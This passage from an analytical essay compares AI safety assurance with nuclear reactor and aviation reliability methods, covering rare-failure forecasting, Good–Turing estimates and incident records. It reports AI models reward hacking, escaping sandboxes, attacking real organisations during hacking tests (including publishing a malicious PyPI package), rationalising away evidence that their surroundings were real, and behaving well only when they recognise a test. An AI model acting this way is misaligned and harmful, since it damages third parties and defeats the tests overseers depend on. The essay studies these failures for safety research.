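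Researchers soon understood the effect better. In 2025 others produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports, and found it in models with only half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers reported that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to reverse it. By 2026 developers were deliberately looking for it. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to "reward hack", or cheat at a task to get a high score in training. In a simulated hacking exercise, this version attacked an outside company in 38 per cent of runs. None of the eight ordinary Claude models that Anthropic tested did so.

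A failure that surprised experts in early 2025 was on developers' lists about a year later. Researchers' experiments had led to its inclusion before it caused a known accident. Nuclear researchers learned about crumbling fuel at Halden in much the same way. People who think AI's failure space differs from nuclear's only in degree can fairly count this as a success.

Researchers mostly gained a rule of thumb that training a model to misbehave in one way may make it misbehave in others. Fermi could calculate from his small piles how a larger one would behave, but researchers cannot calculate from a set of training examples which other behaviours will change or by how much. They had to run the experiment to learn that the security class made such a difference.

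### Forecasting rare failures from a small sample

Once developers have identified a type of failure, they can try to predict how often it will happen. By the 3/n rule, a model that answers 1,000 test questions without failing could still have a failure rate as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), which would mean millions of failures over billions of answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to get more information from the same test.

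The method relies on the variation in a model's answers. A model asked 10,000 times, in the same words, for instructions to make chlorine gas may refuse 9,999 times and comply once. Each question therefore has its own probability of producing the bad behaviour, which can be measured even if every answer the tester sees is a refusal. This is like checking the temperature of a reactor's fuel cladding instead of waiting to see whether it breaks.

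Jones and colleagues looked at the questions with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability for the worst question that one would expect to find among n questions. They found that it tends to grow according to

log(1/Q(n)) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are numbers fitted to the ten worst questions in the test. In plain terms, each time the number of questions grows tenfold, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 1 in 10^8 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^6 chance (the numbers are invented). The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. It should then fall to 4.5 for 10,000 questions and about 3.4 for 100,000, where the worst question would succeed about once in 2,400 attempts.

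To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured the probabilities for a small number of requests, made a forecast, and compared it with the rest. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also tested whether any of 100,000 sets of instructions for an AI assistant, such as to act as a health adviser, would lead it to choose options that gave it more power or stopped people from shutting it down. The average error in these forecasts was about 5 percentage points.

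Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer in a large number would be harmful. If the separate probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on, this is

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

A million questions that each have a one-in-a-million chance give a total of about 63 per cent, even though no single question looks dangerous.

This is the nearest thing general-purpose AI has to the calculated peak temperature after a pipe break. It is still an estimate, where a reactor's bounding case is meant to be pessimistic. Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts of the worst question were too low 34 per cent of the time. Over all the combinations of sample sizes and models they tried, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, although 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per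 cent must have missed by an average of at least

(1.7 − 0.72 × 1) ÷ 0.28 = 3.5 powers of ten,

which is a factor of about 3,000. A developer could allow for this with a safety margin, as reactor engineers do, but a margin of 3,000 would rule out most useful models. Larger tests gave better forecasts, so more data would probably shrink it.

The forecasts, like the 3/n rule, also assume that future users will behave like the testers. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who change their approach after each refusal or people who find new uses for a model. Their largest trial covered 500,000 questions, far fewer than a popular model receives in a day.

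The method works only once someone has named the behaviour. It can estimate the chance that a model explains how to make chlorine gas, but it would not have led anyone to ask whether training on insecure code produces praise for Nazis. *PosteriorBench* (2026) also starts from a given behaviour. It addresses the related problem of generating realistic examples of a rare behaviour, so that developers can study what it would look like and when it would happen. None of the earlier training methods it tested did better than the simple baseline of sampling the model until there are enough real examples and then training a copy of the model on them. For very rare failures, collecting enough real examples requires a very large number of samples.

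### The hacking tests of 2026

Misconfigured tests let Claude models break into real organisations. Anthropic has published a detailed account of these cases and changed its mind about what they were. All the models were playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which a hacker must find secret information on another machine. A third-party company had built the exercises, and the prompts did not say which systems were off limits.

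Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise, and attacked it in four runs. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the target as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

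Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. The model published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site from which most people install software written in Python. It needed an email address to register and a phone number to get the address, so it tried to find money to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used a password from one of them to get into a security company's database. Early on, it had written that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It later wrote that the internet it could see was fake, partly because the date on the machines was 2026.

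### New failure or old one

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described the first three cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos took a similar view in a post on its blog, *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. He treated the cases as a containment problem, to which the lessons of three decades of computer security still applied. On this reading, the failure was a familiar one, in which someone had left open access that should have been closed.

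By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence became unambiguous. The two faults Anthropic identified were biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that it ought to stop, and recklessness in pursuing its task. It had described milder forms of both in its "system cards", the reports it publishes with new models. Claude Fable 5, for example, had found excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. Anthropic therefore judged the incidents more severe than anything in those reports, but not a new kind of misalignment.

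A separate incident makes it harder to blame only unintended internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, whose testers had deliberately given it internet access.

In its details, the failure was new. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real, and its checks before release did not reveal that the models would behave this badly. The same events can therefore be accurately described as an old failure of containment, a known type of misbehaviour, or something nobody had tried, depending on how narrowly the category is defined.

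The choice is less arbitrary if a category has to work as it does in reactor licensing, where one analysed case covers the rest of its group. "Recklessness" would be a useful category if a model that behaved well in one tempting situation could be relied on to do so in others. After the incidents, Anthropic built three sets of simulations that can test this. In one, it recreated the capture-the-flag exercise and counted runs with a severely harmful action. In another, it gave models ordinary programming work and counted attempts to get out of the sandbox, the closed environment they were supposed to stay in. The third was a simplified copy of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

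| Model | Harmful action in hacking exercise | Attempted escape during programming work | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27 per cent | 70 per cent | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 per cent | 48 per cent | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 per cent | 59 per cent | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 per cent | 26 per cent | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 per cent | 15 per cent | 0 |
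| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 per cent | 0 per cent | 0 |

Results in one column can't substitute for results in the others. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape during programming work, but it did something severely harmful in a third of the hacking exercises. Sonnet 4.6 was the worst at staying in its sandbox but fairly average in the hacking exercises. A developer who had used only the Hugging Face simulation would have passed every model. In the notation of the first section, all these situations belong to a named group, but nobody has found a b such that q(x) ≤ q(b) for every x in the group.

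Overall capability is no better at predicting how often a model will misbehave. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5 both score 155.9 on Epoch AI's capability index, yet Opus 4.7 misbehaved nearly twice as often as Sonnet 5 in both of the simulations that detected any misbehavior.

These percentages are rough. The simulations use an automated tester that tries to provoke bad behaviour, and the models that did harm usually wrote that they thought the situation was fake. Anthropic doesn't know how often such situations arise in real use.

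The methods of Jones and colleagues are designed for a failure that happens once in a million ordinary questions. The 82 per cent shows that Mythos 5's failure was common, but only in a situation that no one had thought to create. A few dozen runs of the right exercise would have exposed it before release, so it was predictable in principle. Anthropic expects that other gaps of this kind remain in its tests.

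Anthropic also had a chance to notice a problem during training. It had made two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained with exercises that rewarded the model for giving up when a task was legitimately blocked. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs and so too small to act on. Staff also found that version much more pleasant to use. Anthropic released it and now thinks that was a mistake.

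Readers of Anthropic's system cards in the spring of 2026 were in roughly the same position as readers of Rasmussen's study before Three Mile Island. They had a fair idea of the type of trouble to expect but not of what would set it off. Reactor engineers had an advantage, because once they asked the right question they could calculate what a small leak would do with the pumps running or switched off, and apply much of the answer to other plants of the same design. Anthropic can run its new exercise on every future model, but a good result for one model would not justify skipping the exercise for the next.

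## Whether surprises become rarer with experience

If AI is merely younger than nuclear power, the exercise that Anthropic added after its hacking incidents was an ordinary step towards maturity. Developers would add each new type of failure to the list, leaving fewer to discover, and surprises would become rarer. Anyone with good enough records could test this prediction by checking whether the share of failures that belong to a previously unseen type falls over time. A fall in the total number of failures would not confirm it, because developers can suppress the failures they know about while unfamiliar ones keep appearing as fast as ever.

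### An estimate from codebreaking

The mathematician Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out how to estimate that share while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published the method in 1953. Sort every recorded failure into a type, then count the types that appear exactly once. If there are s of these among n failures,

chance that the next failure is of an unseen type ≈ s/n.

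Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 failures, including 50 types that have appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new type is 50/1,000, or 5 per cent.

This works because the next failure to arrive is in almost the same position as one picked at random from the 1,000 and treated as the last to arrive. The picked failure would have been a surprise only if no other failure in the record had the same type, which is true of 50 of them. The next failure is very slightly less likely to be new, because it follows 1,000 failures rather than 999, so the estimate is a little too high on average.

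This method does not require knowing how many types exist. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, used it in software testing to estimate the chance that one more test input would reveal something new. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, use it to estimate how many users of a new program will meet a bug that its testers missed. Their estimate, which they call an upper bound, is one only on average. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs and 25 bug reports, the estimate averaged 29.3 per cent and the true figure 27.7 per cent, but the estimate was too low in nearly half of the runs.

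The method assumes the system stays the same while the failures accumulate. A record that covers many releases mixes failures from what are effectively different programs, and Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn that an estimate from such a record never settles. They also warn against using public bug archives, because people usually report a bug only once, no matter how many users encounter it. Common bugs then look rare, and the estimate comes out too high.

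The analyst must also sort the failures the same way throughout. If every failure counts as its own type, s equals n and the estimate is 100 per cent. If there are only two types, "misuse" and "malfunction", the estimate soon drops to zero. Splitting a category halfway through the record can create a burst of surprises even if nothing in the world has changed.

Even a sound estimate measures only how often new types of failure appear. Lewis and colleagues judged the list of reactor accidents by whether the accidents missing from it carried less risk than those on it. A 5 per cent chance of a new type would easily meet that standard if the new types were mild, but might fall far short of it if one were catastrophic.

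### Counting melted cores

Nobody appears to have published a Good–Turing estimate for reactor accidents, and serious accidents are too few to support one. People have instead argued about how often reactor cores melt and whether the accident record agrees with the industry's calculations.

Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight commercial reactors whose fuel had melted significantly in 15,247 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is one in about 1,900 reactor-years. Areva, the French manufacturer, had calculated that its new design would suffer core damage once in about 1.4 million reactor-years, and the American company Westinghouse had calculated once in about 2 million for its own. If the world's reactors had all been as safe as Areva's figure, the expected number of accidents over that period would have been

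15,247 ÷ 1,400,000 ≈ 0.01.

Raju concluded with extremely high confidence that the record rules out such figures, even if safety improved exponentially. But neither design had yet entered service, so none of the accidents involved them. The record is therefore better evidence against the industry's habit of trusting its calculations than against these two designs.

The observed rate also depends on which accidents and reactors people count. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide for the NRC, collects several versions of the rate. The table combines some of them with Raju's.

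| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Rate: one in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage at any reactor ever connected to a grid, including early experimental ones | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 |
| Significant melting at commercial reactors | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima's three reactors as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 2,500 |
| Only Chernobyl and Fukushima's three reactors | 4 | 14,500 | 3,600 |
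| Fukushima's three reactors, among boiling-water reactors with similar containments | 3 | 1,900 | 600 |
| American water-cooled reactors only | 1 | 3,840 | 3,800 |

American plant owners, by contrast, had calculated rates between one in 250,000 and one in 10,000, with a median of about one in 20,000, the same figure that Rasmussen's team gave in 1975.

The American record is consistent with a rate of one accident in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the expected number of accidents in 3,840 reactor-years is 0.19, and the chance of at least one is about 17 per cent, so a single accident is only mild bad luck. The worldwide record is much harder to reconcile with that rate, which gives a chance of roughly 1 in 7,000 of six or more accidents in 15,247 reactor-years. But the rate is for American plants, and the worldwide total includes a Soviet RBMK and two French gas-cooled reactors.

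Siu and colleagues object to pooling for this reason. Dividing accidents by reactor-years treats plants as identical and unchanging, but owners have repeatedly modified them after accidents and new analysis. They conclude that such rates are too crude for licensing, although they think analysts should re-examine their methods when the rates and the calculations differ widely.

The objection is sound, but it also weakens the argument that reactors have matured. If plants differ too much for old accidents to indicate how safe they are now, then decades without a serious accident at other plants are weak evidence too. Confidence in the low figures must then come from the risk models, whose reliability is limited by how completely they list the possible accidents.

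### Fewer accidents, but no milder at the extreme

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) used a broader measure in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*. They compiled 174 accidents at nuclear facilities between 1946 and 2014 and assigned a dollar cost to each. They acknowledged the objection that a changing industry provides no fixed basis for statistics, but replied that insurers successfully price the risks of people and firms who also learn from their accidents.

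The rate of accidents costing at least $20 million fell from the 1970s and dropped sharply after Chernobyl. It then levelled off at about 2 or 3 per 1,000 reactors per year. The median cost of an accident also fell after Three Mile Island, from $283 million to $77 million, although better reporting of small accidents may explain part of this.

The most expensive accidents did not follow the same pattern. After 1980, the chance that an accident above the $20 million threshold would cost more than x million dollars was roughly

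(x/20)^(−0.55).

Each tenfold increase in cost therefore makes an accident only about 3.5 times rarer. One accident in 45 should cost over $20 billion. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the cost of all 174 accidents. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) similarly reports that the rate of incidents fell by about 70 per cent after Chernobyl, but that the pattern of large losses did not change significantly. The two studies disagree about whether that pattern got worse around 1980, but neither found an improvement.

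The reactor record only partly supports the maturity argument. Experience clearly made accidents rarer overall, but the accidents that cause most of the total damage are so few that decades of data can barely show whether they have become rarer too.

### The precursor programme

The best nuclear evidence on surprises comes from near misses. In 1979, following a recommendation by Lewis and colleagues, the NRC began searching plant owners' reports for "precursors", equipment faults or upsets that could have led to a damaged core. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event usually qualifies if it raised the chance of core damage by at least one in a million. Analysts calculate this chance with a risk model of the plant, by asking what else would have had to fail.

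*Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a typical year, in which plant owners submitted 165 reports. Analysts dismissed 141 of them at the first screening and ultimately counted ten precursors. Six of the ten involved emergency diesel generators or their supporting equipment. Half a century earlier, Rasmussen's team had warned about the loss of this kind of emergency power.

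There were 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten years since the programme began. More importantly for the question of surprises, Hunter reports that the programme had identified no new ways for components to fail. If none of the 74 was of a new type, the 3/n rule gives a limit of

3/74 ≈ 4 per cent

on the chance that the next one will be, at 95 per cent confidence. This is decent evidence that the list of component failures has converged for a stable group of American plants.

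It is weaker evidence about accidents that nobody has imagined. The analysts score each event with models of known accident sequences, so an event that matters for an unknown reason may get a low score and drop out. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin liner. Engineers knew that the acid corroded steel but had not expected the corrosion to get that far unnoticed.

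The precursors are also as uneven as the accidents. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65 per cent of the total risk. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, used a much larger database of precursors and attributed 95 per cent of the risk to causes outside the plant's own systems. Experience with pumps and valves would do little to reveal those causes.

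### How much failure-free running is enough

Two papers from 1993 explain why even a long record without accidents usually can't settle the matter when the target is very strict.

Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once per billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot feasibly demonstrate such a rate. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would shorten this to 34 years, but engineers would have to start again after any significant change to the software.

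Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by having several teams write the same program separately, so that a fault in one version would not appear in the others. Butler and Finelli argued that nobody could demonstrate the necessary independence without equally long tests. In an earlier experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programs written separately to one specification failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

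Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose engineers know nothing about a system's failure rate λ and treat every rate as equally likely. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

∫e^(−λ(t₀+t)) dλ ÷ ∫e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a perfect year justifies only even odds on a second. Justifying 99 per cent confidence in the next year takes 99 perfect years. Engineers can justify more confidence if they start with good reasons to expect reliability, but then most of their confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the operating record.

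Confirming that reactors meet a target of one meltdown in 100,000 reactor-years would require 300,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. The world's 400 or so reactors would take about 750 years to accumulate that much operating experience.

### Whether analysis ever bounded reactors

These figures support two sociologists' argument that nobody has ever bounded reactor accidents. That argument challenges both people who see a difference in kind, who say that engineers can bound these accidents, and people who see a difference of degree, who say that engineers gradually learned to.

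In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which began as a study of Three Mile Island, Charles Perrow called a system "complex" if its parts can affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't quickly understand, and "tightly coupled" if trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. He argued that in a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into a disaster, however careful everyone is. Extra safety devices add parts that can interact. At Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, a metal plate that designers had added for safety came loose in 1966 and blocked the coolant, melting some of the fuel. Perrow thought society should abandon nuclear power.

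Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, apply the same theory to AI and infer that severe incidents are inevitable over time. The weakness of this claim is that it sets no time limit, so it is hard to name a record that would disprove it. Since Three Mile Island, American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown, but by the 3/n rule this shows only that meltdowns happen less than about once in 1,300 reactor-years. Perrow could still say that not enough time has passed.

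John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that every test and calculation rests on assumptions, such as that the test resembles real use, and that a few of these will be wrong even though competent people had good reasons to accept them. His earlier work gives the example of an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its roof in flight in 1988. Engineers had expected a crack in the skin to stop at a reinforcing strip and release the pressure safely, but many tiny cracks joined up instead.

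Airliners are nevertheless very safe, and Downer denies that formal analysis can explain this, for much the same reasons as Butler and Finelli. He credits long service and stable designs. The world's airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, investigators examine every crash, and manufacturers change their designs slowly enough that the lessons still apply. After the Aloha pilots landed their damaged aircraft, for example, regulators changed how airlines inspect old aircraft. Reactors have no comparable history, because there are only a few hundred of them, in many designs, and the public will not accept repeated meltdowns as a way to learn.

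Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that some groups run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few disasters. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a power company with a nuclear plant. The staff trained constantly, checked one another's work, and let the person who knew most make urgent decisions, whatever their rank. They also reported their own mistakes. In one well-known case, a sailor on a carrier reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. Commanders diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the sailor received a commendation.

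This work makes it hard to believe that disasters depend only on a system's structure, but it is less convincing as proof that good organisations can prevent them. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the apparently successful American nuclear weapons programme and found a series of alarming near misses that fitted Perrow's theory better. Carriers also launch and land aircraft many times a day, so their crews get the frequent feedback that Downer considers essential.

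Downer's argument is strongest against very low calculated accident rates, and it gives good grounds for distrusting a manufacturer's estimate of one in 2 million. It does not apply to the decay heat curve or the limit on how much iodine a core contains, because neither depends on estimating how often anything fails. Engineers bounded some of what an accident could do, even if they never bounded how often one would happen, and the comparison with AI should rest on that narrower achievement.

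### What AI incident records can show

No usable data series exists for general-purpose AI. Such a series would need failures classified consistently over several years, a measure of how much people used the systems, and systems that stayed roughly the same. The public databases meet none of these conditions.

AI incident databases record more incidents each year. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer project, recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But far more people were using AI, and for more things, so the rate per use may have risen or fallen. The dates are also unreliable. The 109 entries added between February and April 2026 include older events that the database's editors found by searching news from the Balkans and south-eastern Europe (AI Incident Database, 2026).

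The entries also don't resemble a random sample. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that such databases rely on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the filters an incident must pass. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it. The database's editors then have to pick up the report and judge it relevant. Dramatic and novel incidents are more likely to get through. This bias is particularly bad for a Good–Turing estimate, because journalists may cover the first incident of a kind and ignore later ones.

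The most careful catalogue so far covers AI agents, which are models that can act through other software. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source and merged duplicates to get 487 records. They say the records cannot be used to calculate failure rates, because nobody knows how many agents were running without incident. Only 81 of the 336 records in their main group involved real harm, and many of the others were demonstrations by researchers.

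Their catalogue is useful for showing how much depends on the sorting. Kumar and colleagues matched 451 of the records to a standard list of ten security risks for agents, and every one fitted somewhere. With ten types, at most ten can have appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next record is of a new type is at most

10/451 ≈ 2 per cent.

The risks are so broad that almost any failure would fit one of them, so the field's apparent maturity doesn't show that developers have little left to discover. InjecAgent, a standard set of 1,054 tests for agents, covers only three of the twelve points of attack in the registry. All of its tests involve an attacker, but 92 of the registry's records are failures that no attacker triggered. In one of these, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a company's live database.

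The history of security flaws in ordinary software offers some support for the maturity argument. Most newly disclosed flaws are of known types, and new types appear much less often. An attack that overfills a program's memory helped a worm spread across the early internet in 1988, and programmers still make the mistake that allowed it.

New classes of failure keep appearing in AI. In 2013, researchers reported that imperceptible changes to an image can fool a classifier. In 2022 they gave the name "prompt injection" to hidden or hostile text that overrides a model's instructions, and by early 2023 they had shown that an attacker could plant such text in a web page for a model to read later. They reported emergent misalignment in 2025. We can't infer a trend from these dates, because more researchers are looking every year and they choose which findings to name. But the examples suggest that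 AI may be slow to mature because new abilities create new classes of failure. Planting instructions in a web page, for instance, was pointless until developers let models read web pages.

### Rare events on the road

Self-driving cars should offer better data, since companies record every mile. In *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University uses these cars to explain why experience may help less than people expect. He argues that the benefit of fixing surprises depends on how they are distributed.

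Take two fleets that each meet one surprise per million miles, and suppose that engineers permanently fix every type the first time it appears (the numbers are invented). In the first fleet there are 100 types of surprise, each of which happens once in 100 million miles. After a billion miles, the share of surprises that remains is

e^(−10) ≈ 0.005 per cent,

and the next one is about 22 billion miles away. In the second fleet there are a million types, each of which happens once in a trillion miles. After the same billion miles the engineers have fixed about 1,000 types, but

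e^(−0.001) ≈ 99.9 per cent

of the surprises remain. The fleet still meets one every million miles, and all that work has made almost no difference.

Good and Turing's method can distinguish the two fleets. If engineers logged 1,000 surprises in each without fixing any, nearly every type in the first fleet would have appeared several times, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is a new type would be close to zero. In the second fleet, almost every type would have appeared only once, so the estimate would be close to 100 per cent.

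Real software can have a tail of this sort. Edward Adams of IBM reported in 1984 that about a third of the faults in several of the company's products would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Driving has such a tail too, though nobody outside the companies can say how heavy it is. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and a number of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. Waymo had programmed them to handle a dark traffic light, which was a familiar event, but they sometimes asked its staff for confirmation. With hundreds of lights out at once, the requests overloaded the staff that all the cars relied on, much as one tsunami disabled several generators.

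Even so, self-driving cars have become very safe in ordinary traffic. Waymo's researchers reported that its cars had about 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, than human drivers would have had. This is compatible with Koopman's argument, because a system can become much safer overall while new kinds of problems keep appearing.

### Vast use and short lives

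General-purpose AI accumulates operating experience far faster than reactors or airliners. A model that answers a billion prompts a day answers 150 billion in 150 days. If none of those answers caused a particular kind of disaster, the 3/n rule would put its rate below one in 50 billion. By counting prompts instead of years, a developer could reach in months the kind of figure that Butler and Finelli thought unattainable.

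Developers often replace a model within months. Some experience carries over, because people, tools and known attacks stay much the same, but the strict statistical argument starts again from zero. The precursor programme's reassuring result came from plants that owners had modified but whose basic designs had stayed the same for decades. Downer's explanation of aviation's record also depends on designs that change slowly.

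On this point the evidence favours a difference of degree. Developers choose how quickly to replace their models, and a company could keep one in service for ten years. It could sort the failures in its logs by a fixed scheme and publish the Good–Turing estimate each month. A falling estimate would be good evidence for the maturity argument. An estimate that stayed high after billions of uses would suggest a tail like the second fleet's, which no realistic amount of experience could exhaust. The company would have to detect failures automatically, and users who found new uses for the unchanged model would still disturb the estimate.

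### Learning from accidents one survives

Aviation learned from its crashes because each did limited damage. The worst, a collision between two airliners at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people, but investigators could still study it. La Porte's group noticed that the organisations they studied could not work by trial and error where the next error might leave no chance to try again. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point in 2002 about human extinction, which would leave nobody to apply the lesson.

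Most AI failures are small, and developers can learn from them as airlines learn from theirs. But a clean record is almost no evidence about the risk of human extinction, the catastrophe that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Anyone able to examine the record must have survived, so it will contain no extinctions, however likely they were.

Near misses are the obvious substitute, and Wei and Heim recommend that governments consider ways to collect reports of them. They single out aviation's voluntary system, in which crew members have less reason to fear punishment because they report to NASA instead of the agency that regulates airlines. By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted laws requiring reports of incidents specific to general-purpose AI.

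Near misses help people anticipate disasters only if both have the same causes. Wheatley and colleagues found signs that the largest nuclear accidents, which they call "dragon kings", do not fit the statistical pattern of the rest, possibly because a separate process made them escalate. If AI catastrophes are similar, a long list of minor incidents might give little warning of them.

Someone also has to judge how close each near miss came to an accident. When South Texas Project's first reactor lost outside power in July 2024, the NRC could estimate the chance of core damage, at four in a million, because its analysts had a model of everything else that would have had to fail. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for the malicious package that Mythos 5 published on PyPI.

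## Whether a system that reacts to its tests can have a design basis

Statistical estimates from testing and experience are valid only if a system behaves in a test as it does in use. Steel easily meets this condition, since it cracks in a laboratory much as it would in a power station if the pressure, temperature and water chemistry match. Language models may not meet it, because they increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Of the proposed differences between AI and reactors, this one seems the most likely to be a difference in kind.

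In the notation of the first section, a safety argument needs q(x) ≤ q(b) ≤ L, where b is the bounding case. But someone who tests an AI model usually observes only an imitation of b, which we can call b′. The argument then needs a further condition,

q(b) ≤ q(b′),

or at least a known limit on how far q(b) can exceed q(b′). If the model behaves better in the imitation, a pass means little, even if the tester has picked the right worst case.

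Reactor engineers have also failed to meet this condition. In June 1985, two valves at the Davis-Besse plant failed to reopen against a large pressure difference when the reactor needed water. Plant owners had commonly tested such valves with little pressure across them, and in 1989 the NRC asked owners to show that their valves would work in an accident. Once engineers knew that pressure mattered, they could include it in the test or calculate its effect. A valve's behaviour depends on fairly few such factors.

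### Evident and hidden failures

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Soares leads it. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil risk assessor applies industrial safety's distinction between evident and hidden failures to AI. An evident failure, such as a flat tyre, becomes obvious in normal operation, but a hidden one does not. A driver discovers a flat spare, for example, only when another tyre has gone flat. Hidden failures often affect emergency equipment, so they tend to make other accidents worse.

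Reactors have a lot of equipment that can fail in this way, and operators test it regularly. Suppose an emergency generator breaks down unnoticed at a rate of λ per hour, and staff test it every T hours. On average, a breakdown lasts half the interval before they find it, so the chance that the generator is broken when the plant needs it is about λT/2. If λ is one in a million and T is 730 hours, or about a month, the chance is about 1 in 2,700 (the numbers are invented).

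Now suppose that the test misses a tenth of the faults, which remain until an overhaul every ten years, or 87,600 hours. The chance becomes

0.9 × λ × 730/2 + 0.1 × λ × 87,600/2 ≈ 0.0047,

or about 1 in 210. The faults that the test misses now account for 93 per cent of the risk. Staff could test the generator every day instead of every month and barely reduce it.

MIRI's essay also claims that training can turn evident failures into hidden ones. Testers sometimes put a model in a simulated situation where it has a reason to deceive them. If developers then train the model to pass such tests, they reward honesty, but they also reward recognizing the test and behaving well until it ends, which earns the same score. Testing can harm a generator too, and in 1984 the NRC moved to reduce cold, fast starts because they wore out the engines. But a worn engine is more likely to fail its next test,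 so later tests can reveal the damage.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained two models to reason about rules against deception before acting (OpenAI, *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, 2025). In tests, the rate at which o3 deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, and the rate for the smaller o4-mini fell from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent. OpenAI cautioned that the models had also become more aware of being tested, which might have affected the results.

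The share of runs in which o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent. That 2.2-point rise is too small to explain the 12.6-point fall in misbehaviour, unless o3 often recognised tests without mentioning it. The training therefore probably removed a good deal of real misbehaviour and may have hidden some of the rest.

### Models that suspect a test

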